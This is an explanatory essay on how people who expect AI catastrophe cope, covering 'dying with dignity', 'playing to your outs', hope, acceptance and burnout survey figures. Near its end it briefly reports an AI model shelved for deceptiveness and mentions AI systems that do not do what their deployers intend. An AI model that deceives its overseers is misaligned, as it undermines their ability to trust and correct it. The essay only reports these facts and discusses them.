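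The curve fits how Yudkowsky described his own career. He wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%, and that this had burned him out "to some degree". He did not regret it, but by 2022 he was trying a little less hard. If an hour's work adds 25 times as much to the chance of survival when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%, it made sense for him to exhaust himself early and ease off later.

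However, this reasoning relies on the old goal of survival. An hour's work earns as many dignity points when the chance of survival is 1% as when it is 50%, so someone who cared only about dignity would have had no reason to ease off. Yudkowsky seems to use the new goal for morale and for choosing what to work on, while the probability of survival still affects how hard he works.

He had drawn a harsher lesson from the same curve in November 2017. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is an invented conversation between Coral, a computer security expert, and Amber, who has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company's head doesn't take security seriously. Coral puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. That fivefold improvement, worth about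 2.3 bits, would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%, but here the chance still rounds to 0.0%. Coral concludes that people have to "triage" their efforts and give up on what they can't save.

Amber could, at least in principle, back a safer drone company instead. People who want humanity to survive can't switch to a different humanity with better prospects, so Coral's advice doesn't apply to the goal as a whole, though it does apply to particular research projects and to how people divide their lives between AI safety and everything else they value. People can use log odds to rank projects by how much they help humanity survive, but not to decide how much to give up for a small improvement.

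### Why he objects to convenient assumptions

Much of the post consists of imagined questions with Yudkowsky's answers. One questioner proposes to act as if a clever plan will work, though it almost certainly won't, because if it can't work then "we're all dead anyways". They defend this as an expected value calculation, arguing that if humanity survives only where the plan succeeds, nothing is lost by ignoring every other possibility.

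Yudkowsky regards this as a way of escaping from unpleasant thoughts. One difficulty is that people can use the same excuse repeatedly. Suppose a researcher's plan needs AI progress to slow down, today's training methods to stay in use and the leading company to adopt the researcher's proposal. The researcher gives each of these a 20% chance and assumes it anyway, because the plan is hopeless without it. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is:

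0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The researcher is now preparing for a situation with a 0.8% chance of arising, and has stopped thinking about the other 99.2%. If humanity gets lucky in some other way, the researcher will be badly placed to help.

Yudkowsky's main reply to the expected-value argument is that if humanity survives, it probably won't be in the kind of world the questioner has assumed. He thinks survival would come from something turning out to be easier than he expects, in a way nobody chose in advance. People could exploit such a surprise only if they still had an accurate picture of their situation and the resources to act. He had made the same point in a conversation that MIRI published in November 2021, where he called this kind of surprise a "miracle" and suggested that the best way to prepare for an unknown one was probably to try "to die with more dignity" in the world he actually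 expected.

In that conversation he also gave the example of building a team that could run large, secret machine-learning projects with trustworthy staff. He had a few ideas for experiments that required such projects, but nobody seemed able to run one. He thought any lucky break would probably call for such a team, so he wanted to build one in advance. Bensinger later made a similar suggestion about training existing research groups to run experiments extremely well. Another reader's example was electing a president who understood the danger. This would make the American government more likely to act on a serious warning from scientists, as it did after Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb, though it wouldn't solve alignment.

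These preparations also depend on assumptions, since a skilled team is of little use if nobody finds a promising experiment. But they would help under many kinds of luck, while the researcher's plan needs three particular things to go right. The objection also applies much more strongly to believing an assumption than to working on one. A field can sensibly have one group prepare for slow AI progress and another for fast progress, provided both know how likely their scenario is. Christiano, who was much less pessimistic, agreed that people who reason that success "has to be X" have very often doomed themselves from the start.

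### Panic, comforting lies and plain speech

Yudkowsky's other rules have a similar basis. He tells people not to panic in public, because others would associate the belief that AI is dangerous with people who can't control themselves. This would leave everyone who holds the belief in a weaker position if an unexpected chance appeared.

Yudkowsky also rejects lying to keep people's spirits up. If hope does appear, he argues, the people who see it will need others to act with them quickly, and those others must understand the situation and trust what they hear. Colleagues who have been told for years that everything is fine will not understand the situation or trust the person who told them so. When an imagined questioner suggests exaggerating how much hope there is to raise money, Yudkowsky treats this as one of many ethical violations that desperate people wrongly expect to work.

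Yudkowsky admits that speaking plainly risks leading some listeners to despair or do something reckless. He replies that he had tried for some time to avoid alarming people, that this hadn't particularly worked, and that no promising plan was left for a panic to disrupt. He also thinks that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked openly about the danger.

His claim that there was nothing left to disrupt depends entirely on his near-certainty of doom. Someone who put the chance of doom at 30% would think many existing plans could still succeed, and would have more reason to worry about scaring off the people needed to carry them out. That person could still accept the rule against lying, since the argument about trust applies at any level of pessimism.

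### How much of it was a joke

The post was hard to interpret because Yudkowsky published it on April Fools' Day, with a title presenting "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. In the last exchange, a questioner asks whether it is all a joke. He answers "Why, of course!" but adds that it is also a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever became that desperate. The questioner asks how to decide which version to believe, and he tells them to work out what is true and consider nothing else. He had explained just beforehand that he wanted to give people who might react badly an easy way to back out.

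In an Effective Altruism Forum comment that Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed, Bensinger soon clarified that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The title was absurd because neither a high doom estimate nor a way of motivating oneself is a strategy. The last answer was a joke because it half pretended that everything before it was a joke too. In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky was sincere in describing what he believed at the time and in suggesting that others who shared his pessimism adopt the same attitude.

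Bensinger also distinguished Yudkowsky's opinion from MIRI's policy. He said a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought success very unlikely and would plan accordingly. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not tell its researchers what to believe or how to motivate themselves. In his 2021 survey, five MIRI staff put the risk from AI systems that don't do what their deployers intend at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

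This pessimism was not entirely new either. A newspaper had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances later rose above 10%, after a conference in Puerto Rico where important figures in the field seemed cooperative and well informed. It fell again as he lost confidence in them and in the political situation.

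The "0%" was not literal, since adding any number of bits to a chance of exactly zero would leave it at zero. But one reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Bensinger took him to mean a chance too low to estimate accurately, which would probably stay below 10% even after a lot of progress. He said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. This vagueness matters more when chances are measured in bits, as Yudkowsky measured them, than when they are given as ordinary probabilities. Survival chances of 1% and one in a million both mean near-certain doom, but they are about 7 and 20 bits short of even odds, respectively.

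The joke also fits badly with the advice to speak plainly. One reader took so long to decide whether the post expressed Yudkowsky's real views that they hesitated to call it candid. The joke let anxious readers avoid taking the post seriously, but it also made it easy for everyone else to misunderstand him.

### Does the new scale help?

A commenter pointed out that pursuing log odds is not quite the same as pursuing survival, because the two goals can lead to different choices when a gamble is involved. Yudkowsky replied that in the long run people should try to maximize the actual probability of survival. He meant dignity as a short-term target that would lead them in the right direction until humanity had climbed off the flat bottom of the curve. Another commenter compared this to training a game-playing AI by rewarding it for each level it clears, when the real aim is to finish the game.

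Rewards of this kind make sense if early progress leads to later progress. Starting from a survival chance of 0.1%, the first five bits raise it only to about 3%, while the next five raise it to about 51%. The early bits are valuable mainly because somebody may add to them. Yudkowsky accepts that enough bits would mean survival, but he tells readers not to get their hopes up, because he expects people to find only a few before everyone dies. For a reader who fully accepts that forecast, a dignity point earned at 0.1% is worth only the tenth of a percentage point it adds to the chance of survival.

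A reader who thinks Yudkowsky may be wrong has a better reason to work, and doesn't need a new scale to see it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a view of AI that gives humanity a 0.1% chance, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 50%. A project worth one bit in either case would add, on average:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16.7 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

About 95% of the benefit comes from the possibility that the pessimistic view is wrong. Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for surprises also depends on that possibility. But a person in this position puts the overall chance of survival at about 5%, so their estimate was never really 0.1%.

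Even if the forecast is certain, the ordinary goal gives people a strong reason to act. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average. But such numbers don't motivate people. Log odds may help by giving them a sense of progress, though this depends on the person. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the aim of maximising log odds but rejects the phrase "dying with dignity" as demotivating. Bensinger liked the approach but would not recommend it to everyone, and advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

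Yudkowsky does not seem to rely on the scale much. When he explained in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, in December 2025, how he copes with the approaching end of the world, he didn't mention log odds or dignity points. He credited a dislike of drama, a refusal to make the end of the world a story about himself, and a simple decision to stay sane. He doubted that these methods would work for many other people. He still insisted on separating what is true from what is beneficial to believe, and people can use that part of the 2022 argument whatever their estimate of doom.

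## Other attitudes proposed for people who expect failure

Many readers accepted that humanity's chances might be very poor but rejected Yudkowsky's way of living with that. In the most prominent reply to the 2022 post, AI_WAIFU called the goal of dying with dignity "tantamount to giving up", regardless of the odds or the best course of action. AI_WAIFU could work hard for a utopia but did not expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity, and did not want to survive and then look back on having aimed for a good death. AI_WAIFU also expected the post to push people towards "ineffective doomerism".

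Yudkowsky had defined dignity so that pursuing it would lead people to the same actions as pursuing survival. That definition doesn't resolve AI_WAIFU's doubt that people could want dignity enough to take those actions.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with the example of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. Success looks less likely every year, but the inventor never reconsiders because the stakes seem too high. The inventor's plans become crazy because they all have to assume that time travel is possible. People who focus on utopia run the same risk, since the more they want an outcome, the harder they may find it to abandon a plan that can't deliver it.

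### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, tried to keep Yudkowsky's realism and drop the talk of dying. His post *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* came out of a conversation about Yudkowsky's post, in which Eli Rose brought up a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Outs are the few developments that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards could still win the game and play as if one of them will come, because trying to limit the damage usually just leads to a slower defeat.

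Suppose a card player is certain to lose within two turns if they defend. If they attack, they have a 10% chance of winning, because they need to draw one of 4 useful cards from the 40 left in the deck. A narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one, so they should attack.

Ladish wrote that his strategy was "identical" to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed. Dying with dignity made him picture a terminally ill patient who was peaceful but no longer fighting. He imagined a player looking for outs as careful and engaged, still playing despite knowing that most possible draws lose. Yudkowsky had told readers not to invest in hope, but Ladish wanted to keep it because thinking about a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning.

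Ladish based his claim that Yudkowsky's tone did harm on a conversation the day before with a leading alignment researcher, who said that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but did not know how large it was. This is one second-hand report about an unnamed person, but it shows that the problem could affect people at the centre of the field as well as anxious newcomers.

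He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was a bad attitude for him and somewhat confident that his own proposal, "playing to your outs", was good for people like him. He was not very confident that it would suit people in general.

### Unknown outs and rash plans

The best criticism of Ladish's post came in the comments, where Joe Collman pointed out that card players know what is in their deck, while nobody knows all of humanity's outs. A researcher may mistake something for an out, or may know only a small share of the real ones and ruin others without noticing. For example, someone who believes that delaying AI is the only hope may find a very harmful way of delaying it reasonable, without thinking to ask whether anyone has a better idea.

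A second commenter added that one of the outs may be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats gambling on one card. This commenter thought the advice amounted to learning more about the game, and that Ladish should therefore drop the slogan.

Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard but thought that increasing dignity was just as hard. He knew of no outs, but he was working on things an out might require and hoped someone would find one. In the post, he had also warned against betting on one unlikely scheme, and he expected most people to spend their time searching for promising research, talented people or policies that would buy time.

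With these qualifications his strategy comes close to Yudkowsky's, but it no longer looks much like the card game. One commenter explained that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can't rank plans by that chance, but they may still sense that one is more dignified than another. The commenter compared the most promising plans to tidying up a program when nobody knows where the bugs are. General tidying is of little use to a player who needs one particular card. So in practice the two slogans can lead people to different work, even if both stand for the same goal.

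The card game analogy also leaves out the downsides of an action. In many games any win is better than any loss, so a losing player should try anything. A commenter observed that a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%. Someone who looks only for the best available chance of winning will choose it in both cases.

Other readers worried about what would happen if many people followed the advice. One expected a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to their own outs, to do "random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". Collman worried that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem. He expected the post to help a large majority of readers, but thought this benefit could be outweighed by the harm from a few who concluded that only something dangerous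 would work.

Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to one's outs does not justify carrying out bad plans. He found it frustrating to have to say so, and compared it to adding "remember not to murder anyone" to advice about standing up to bullies. He thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He also thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to execute them badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

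### Different attitudes for different people

Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people differ in which danger they face. He told readers to be very picky about advice, because each of them was the world's leading expert on themselves.

He illustrated this with two pieces of advice that circulate on LessWrong. One is to "detach the grim-o-meter", which means to stop trying to match how grim you feel to the state of the world. A detective in a film could sensibly match his mood to the case of one kidnapped child, but a person's mood has too few levels to track a world of billions of people, in which something terrible is always happening. The other is to feel the emotions that match reality. Bensinger thought that each piece of advice helps some people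 but does harm if taken too far, especially by someone who doesn't know about the other. Ladish had detached his own grim-o-meter because it wasn't helping him.

Bensinger's rule is to keep whatever attitude works, which is easier to apply to motivation than to accuracy. People quickly notice whether an attitude gets them working, but they may not notice that it has also made them too optimistic about a favourite project, because the project seems better and they work harder on it.

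The LessWrong writer Ruby addressed this concern in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), written less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, when impressive new AI results had added to the alarm. Ruby expected everyone who thought doom was likely to need their own way of living with that belief, but insisted that whatever they chose keep them in touch with reality. Ruby also advised readers to be gentle with themselves, since coming to terms with the situation might take months, and said they had time to think before doing anything drastic because nobody expected AGI within weeks.

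Ruby also warned about the unilateralist's curse, a hazard that arises when many people can each take the same action without the others' consent. Suppose a public campaign would do more harm than good, and each of 100 people has only a 1% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If no one has tried an obvious plan, it is probably because many people considered it and saw a problem. This answers the worry about a hundred separate players better than anything in Ladish's post, because it gives people a reason to consult others before they act.

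Ruby first advised people to form their own view of the danger before reacting to someone else's. Two laypeople found this hard. One replied that years of reading about alignment had not enabled them to judge which experts were right. The other could imagine being just as persuaded by the right blogs about climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering. A third commenter advised them not to defer to Yudkowsky more than to Christiano or Shulman, saying that he was an outlier even among safety researchers and that his accuracy had not matched his confidence. Someone who takes this advice may not need an attitude towards near-certain doom at all, though the commenter thought that even a 10% chance of it was ample cause for concern.

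### Hope, and what it depends on

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, wrote *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2023) to lift the mood among safety researchers. He called despair "neither instrumentally nor terminally valuable", meaning it neither helps people achieve anything nor is good in itself. His reasons for hope were that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest had gone better than he expected, that few people had yet tried to align large models, and that people respond to evidence.

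A reader asked Hatfield-Dodds to also list the truths he had left out because they didn't encourage hope. He answered that hope is an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. He considered a 90% chance of doom more credible than a 10% chance, and put the chance of having good enough interpretability tools in time at no more than 40%. He had argued only that nobody had grounds for high confidence in doom.

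However, his essay also supports this hope with a list of favourable facts, which an attitude that makes no claim about the facts shouldn't need. It therefore offers two kinds of hope, one that a reader simply chooses and one based on those facts. One of his reasons was that developers might limit or avoid training that rewards a model for results, but companies have since used far more of it. Readers who drew hope from that forecast should now have less, but the change gives those who simply chose to be hopeful no reason to stop.

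*feelings about the end of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone with short timelines and a high expectation of doom who chooses hope, staying calm by intentionally thinking in terms of "we will win". This doesn't make her forecasts less accurate if she keeps the two separate, but she may fail to do so when she has to choose between a plan that assumes victory and one that prepares for defeat. *dying with whimsy* recommends a weaker form of optimism, in which people prepare mentally for disaster while working to avoid it. Its writer thinks this is useful however likely someone believes doom to be, and worries that talking about doom as nearly certain does harm.

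Despair may also have some use. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby guessed that depression sometimes works as a protest, in which the brain withdraws motivation from efforts that aren't working. It could then stop someone from continuing with a hopeless project out of habit. But Ruby noted that depression makes all predictions gloomier, so a depressed researcher is a poor judge of whether the project is hopeless.

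### Accepting the feelings without accepting the outcome

Ruby wrote the longer guide three years after the first, soon after becoming a parent. It compares expecting doom to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness. Ruby's main advice comes from acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy that teaches people to tolerate painful feelings while acting on their values. Ruby advises people to accept their feelings but not the situation that causes them. They may try to feel better by correcting a false belief or changing the world, but not by believing something more comfortable or never thinking about the danger.

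Ruby thought that in the meantime, people who expect failure should keep getting whatever value they can, from good meals and time with their children as well as from work that might help. Ruby thought of this work as "creating space for miracles", much as Yudkowsky had advised people to prepare for lucky surprises.

Ruby also described a temptation to raise one's doom estimate for relief, which few other pessimists mention. Uncertainty is hard to bear, and bad news hurts more when a person still has hope. Someone who decides that doom is certain escapes both. Ruby tried to resist this and keep in mind a small chance of survival, perhaps 3% or 5%.

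In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg recommended a similar attitude, acceptance. In Rodriguez's summary, acceptance means no longer rebelling mentally against reality so that one can act, and it differs from resignation. Greenberg's example is a patient who will probably die, accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Ladish had rejected Yudkowsky's phrase because it made him think of a dying patient who had stopped fighting. Greenberg and Ladish drew opposite lessons about effort from the same situation, which supports Bensinger's view that no single phrase will suit everyone.

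*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) gives Ruby's views on other people's attitudes. Yudkowsky's basically worked for Ruby. Ladish's seemed mostly fine, but Ruby feared that it would lead people to look for a complete path to victory. A reviewer who plays Magic gave the example of a player who stakes everything on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% one, for a total chance of 3%. Ruby thought that complete strategies for AI were too hard to make robust, and that partial gains such as decent interpretability were better targets. Ruby also doubted that many people can stay motivated by winning while believing the odds are very low. Those who manage it may really be motivated by playing well, which would amount to collecting dignity points.

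Ruby was more critical of the writer TurnTrout, who refused to look for "dignified" plans and compared the task to getting his mother out of a locked vault. TurnTrout wanted the remaining time to be valiant and exciting. Ruby agreed with the commitment but thought it sounded like denial. He thought people should first let themselves feel how bad things were.

Two other approaches in the collection rely on calm. Johannes Mayer described working hard against doom while at peace with the belief that the work was futile. Ruby was not sure peace was desirable, since feeling bad seemed appropriate while the world was in danger. A writer called Sarah recommended thinking about AI at work and living the rest of the time as though the future were secure, which she admitted was a form of denial. Ruby thought it was safe to put the fear aside for a few hours but not to try to avoid it altogether.

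Yudkowsky's own advice, from December 2025, is based instead on his view that people under stress sometimes behave badly because they expect to. To get out of bed, he occasionally pictures himself getting up and lets the picture guide his body. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to believe anything false. In the same way, he refuses to picture himself going mad as the end approaches. He calls sanity "a skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn it and should not feel ashamed if they haven't.

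Some readers thought he had addressed the wrong difficulty. One said the problem was less foolish behavior than no longer knowing what a sensible response would be, for example if someone's sense of purpose came from leaving a mark on a world that would outlast them. Another was simply anxious about everyone dying and did not think drama was involved. This reader had slept badly until they stopped reading a book about existential risk at bedtime.

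### Accuracy, motivation and restraint

| Attitude | What it protects best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dying with dignity | Accuracy and restraint | People hear it as giving up and work less |
| Playing to one's outs | Motivation | Rash or conflicting bets on outs that aren't real |
| Choosing hope | Motivation | Favourable evidence gets too much weight |
| Detaching mood from the state of the world | Motivation | The danger stops feeling urgent |
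| Accepting painful feelings | Accuracy | Long distress, with no particular push to act |
| Setting the fear aside outside work | Rest and ordinary life | Occasional relief turns into avoidance |

People can adopt more than one of these attitudes. A commenter on Ladish's post had needed a period of mourning in 2017 but found mourning a bad state of mind for daily work. The commenter expected many people to work better by thinking about outs from day to day, provided they had first absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings about ethics and self-deception. Another reader preferred to face the likelihood of death while AGI was still some way off, arguing that if survival depends on using an unexpected chance at the last moment, people who panic for the first time then will waste it.

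The evidence for all these attitudes is people's own accounts of what helped them. These accounts are reasonable evidence that an attitude can keep someone working, but much weaker evidence about how it affects their accuracy and restraint, which people judge poorly in themselves.

### Whether fear keeps the belief alive

These writers all treat fear as a result of believing in doom. Valentine, however, thinks the fear may partly cause the belief. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, and left in 2018. Two years later he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

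*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) accepted that AI poses a real danger but suggested that many people who worry about it carry an older distress, perhaps from infancy, that affects how they see the world. In Valentine's account, when such people meet, they confirm one another's feeling that things are terrible. This brings some relief but no comfort, so they describe the danger in even darker terms. He compared the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that repeats but seems to rise in pitch forever.

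Valentine also criticised what he saw as the community's main strategy for two decades, frightening people into action. He argued that this makes sense when a house is burning, but when a house is sinking slowly into quicksand, it leaves everyone exhausted and still trapped. He thought people needed a future to aim for, just as a parent who takes a toxic marker from a toddler does better to offer another toy.

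He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt basically as it had in June 2025, people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom, though he did not ask anyone to change course at once. He compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

The first replies were about the date. One commenter said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would refute few of their forecasts. Another noted that slow progress would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but little evidence about how dangerous it will be. The question had become less pressing by late 2026. AI agents had solved a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty and OpenAI had shelved a model for deceptiveness, so the situation no longer felt much like it had in June 2025.

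Forecasts have also moved in both directions, which fits the Shepard tone less well than steadily growing alarm would. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", replied to Valentine that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, which had been a psychological relief. His group shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026.

None of this settles whether fear distorts people's judgement. Valentine pointed out that someone in a burning building can also be having a panic attack, so proof of the fire doesn't show whether they are thinking clearly. A critic replied that showing people are terrified doesn't show that the building is safe, either.

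To illustrate the critic's point, suppose a newcomer gives doom a 20% chance and then learns that a group of thoughtful people find the case for it convincing. If such people would be convinced 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the newcomer's estimate should rise to about 43%. If fear would convince them 90% of the time in either case, their agreement is no evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%. Valentine's theory could therefore cancel the increase, but it gives no reason to go below 20%. The critic noted that many people already put the chance of doom within ten years at 5–20%, and that this is enough to justify much of the same work.

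Feelings can also bias people towards disbelief, and Ruby thinks that most people are too calm because thinking about the danger is painful. Still, Ruby's account of being tempted by certainty suggests that a milder version of Valentine's theory is true of at least some pessimists. The theory is hard to test, as Valentine admitted. One commenter proposed using a standard mood questionnaire to see whether people feel worse after they become convinced of the danger, and whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less convinced. Valentine welcomed the idea. The first measurement alone would not settle much, because people would also feel worse if the danger were real and they had just understood it.

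In the most practical reply to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a commenter accepted much of its diagnosis but said that working flat out now and relaxing in 2028 seemed exactly the wrong way round. If AGI is still some years away, the commenter argued, most people should relax more now and work harder as it gets closer, while a few work flat out in case it comes early. Valentine agreed and said he had not thought relaxing now was a real option. The commenter had already become more relaxed, largely because of burnout.

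## Morale, hopelessness and burnout

People who work on AI risk often mention burnout (exhaustion and loss of motivation after long stress) when they discuss their lives, as Yudkowsky did when he described his career. But people also burn out in many jobs where nobody expects a global catastrophe, so burnout among pessimists doesn't show that pessimism caused it.

### What Greenberg's survey measured

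The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle major global problems. The team asked people whether they found their work psychologically difficult, what the difficulties were and what had helped. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. The number varied because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

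| Problem | Respondents reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected with the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, for oneself or others | 22% |

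The median respondent chose six problems from the list. Fifty-two percent said these problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg explained this by saying that people can struggle a great deal without fitting the particular patterns those diagnoses describe.

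Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the 29% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 110 respondents and nearly 12 with 60. But the respondents were volunteers, and people who find their work distressing may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about distress, which would inflate the figures. People who left because of distress probably never saw the questionnaire, and their absence would lower the figures.

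The survey also included people outside AI safety, since Greenberg's team questioned people working on existential risks, on factory farming and on building the effective altruism community. A forum post in August 2026 nevertheless used the results as evidence about AI safety workers. Its writer acknowledged the difference in a footnote and assumed, without checking, that the AI safety respondents were doing about as badly as the others or worse. The post also estimated that mental health problems reduce the AI safety field's output by 6–7%. That number is little more than a guess, because it came from an AI-generated analysis that the writer had only skimmed.

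Neither Greenberg nor Rodriguez mentioned a question about doom estimates when describing the survey, so the published results can't show whether people with higher estimates are more distressed. Trouble switching off can have other causes, such as spending the day thinking about slaughterhouses. Fear of death is the problem on the list closest to a fear of extinction, and it was the least common of those Greenberg reported. Only about 9% brought it up when respondents described their difficulties in their own words.

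Several respondents wrote that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple complained that the questionnaire gave them no way to report that their mental health had improved.

### Reports from therapists and institutions

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described a common progression. Newcomers may feel a high at first because they have learned something important and found a way to help. Later they may live in a constant low-level state of emergency, unable to slow down. After longer in the field, some burn out, often in cycles of frantic work followed by collapse. The therapists had also seen patients grow more hopeless as they realised the problem was harder than they had thought. This is the most direct evidence that pessimism itself does damage, although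 therapists mainly meet people who are already struggling.

In 2023 a psychotherapist who treats AI safety workers described the problems of six typical clients. One, an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing, had decided that his job was pointless because AI would soon either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway. He had begun to wonder whether to bother exercising or flossing. Another was anxious because nobody could tell her how much time was left. A student had thought about AI safety constantly until he could no longer work on it, and did not understand what had happened. The other three felt alienated from their families, not clever enough to contribute, or unsure whether they were overreacting.

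The distress comes mainly from expecting disaster in only two or three of these cases. The therapist said that such problems also occurred outside AI safety but were much more common among clients who worked on it. One reader unconnected to the field replied that they had all of these problems.

On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties. The institute tests the most advanced AI models. Lee Won-ji (2026) summarised the story in *"Are we making a monster?"* for the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. In that account, four people with knowledge of the situation linked the strain to intense testing before each new release and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving.

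The report shows that the strain was serious enough to take people away from their work. It doesn't show how common this was at the institute or what the affected employees thought about extinction. Tight deadlines would exhaust testers of any product, and fast progress in AI causes both more deadlines and more fear.

Staff at AI companies have described fear more openly. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, who wrote in February, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests that people can know about a danger long before it upsets them. If so, a person's distress may depend less on their doom estimate than on how vivid the danger seems.

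*AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC in September that people still working there were frightened too. Coxon was arguing for a slowdown and describing other people's feelings, so this is weaker evidence than Pham's statement about himself. Fear is also different from burnout, and the colleagues he described were still at work.

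### Hopelessness and the pressure to do more

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope, not from overwork. People are miserable when they expect their work to fail and expect to die if it does. The writer knew many people who took weeks or months off and had exactly the same problem when they came back, as one would expect if tiredness was not the cause.

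Greenberg's figures fit this theory only partly. Burnout was about twice as common as hopelessness or depression. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression had also reported burnout, they would make up only about half of the burned-out group:

29 / 59 ≈ 49%

At least half of the people with burnout therefore did not report hopelessness. Some may have felt hopeless but avoided that answer because it also mentioned depression. Time off could also fail for other reasons, for example if people return to the same manager and habits.

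The most common problems in the survey, guilt and trouble switching off, make most sense for someone who thinks another hour of work could matter, which suggests that this belief could exhaust people too. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Rodriguez told Greenberg that her guilt came partly from feeling special, as if she might be one of the few people able to make a difference. Greenberg agreed that people who don't believe they can change anything may feel excused from trying.

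If this is right, a researcher who gives humanity a 50% chance, where the logistic curve is steepest, may be under more pressure than one who gives it 1%. The more pessimistic researcher has less reason to feel guilty about taking time off, but more reason to doubt that the work is worth doing. A senior programme manager in the field has similarly suggested that burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about the work. Nobody has compared researchers with different doom estimates to test whether the pressure on them differs.

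The two kinds of distress can also alternate in one person. One respondent described swinging between frantic, anxious work and a deep burnout in which they procrastinated. To others, the burnout could look like resignation because the person is doing less. But someone can be too exhausted to work and still believe the work might succeed, and rest helps them more than an argument about humanity's chances.

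Greenberg's reply to people who really are hopeless was that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and anyone who isn't certain still has something to work towards. The first point is reasonable, but few pessimists claim certainty. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 3% may still find that chance too small to motivate them.

Rodriguez also found it helpful to divide the possibilities into those where humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those where AI was never a serious danger, and those where effort decides the outcome. She can help only in the last group, so she lets herself feel sad about the first and acts as though she is in the last. This comes close to the convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky warned against. But Rodriguez doesn't assume that any particular plan will work, and she can reason this way without raising her estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

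### Constant alertness

Some people stay tense because they feel they have to keep watching the danger. Greenberg explained that this state, which psychologists call hypervigilance, prepares the body for drastic action. That is useful in an emergency, but someone who stays in it for months will sleep, digest and think worse. He compared such people to athletes in training, who have to rest even if they care only about winning the Olympics.

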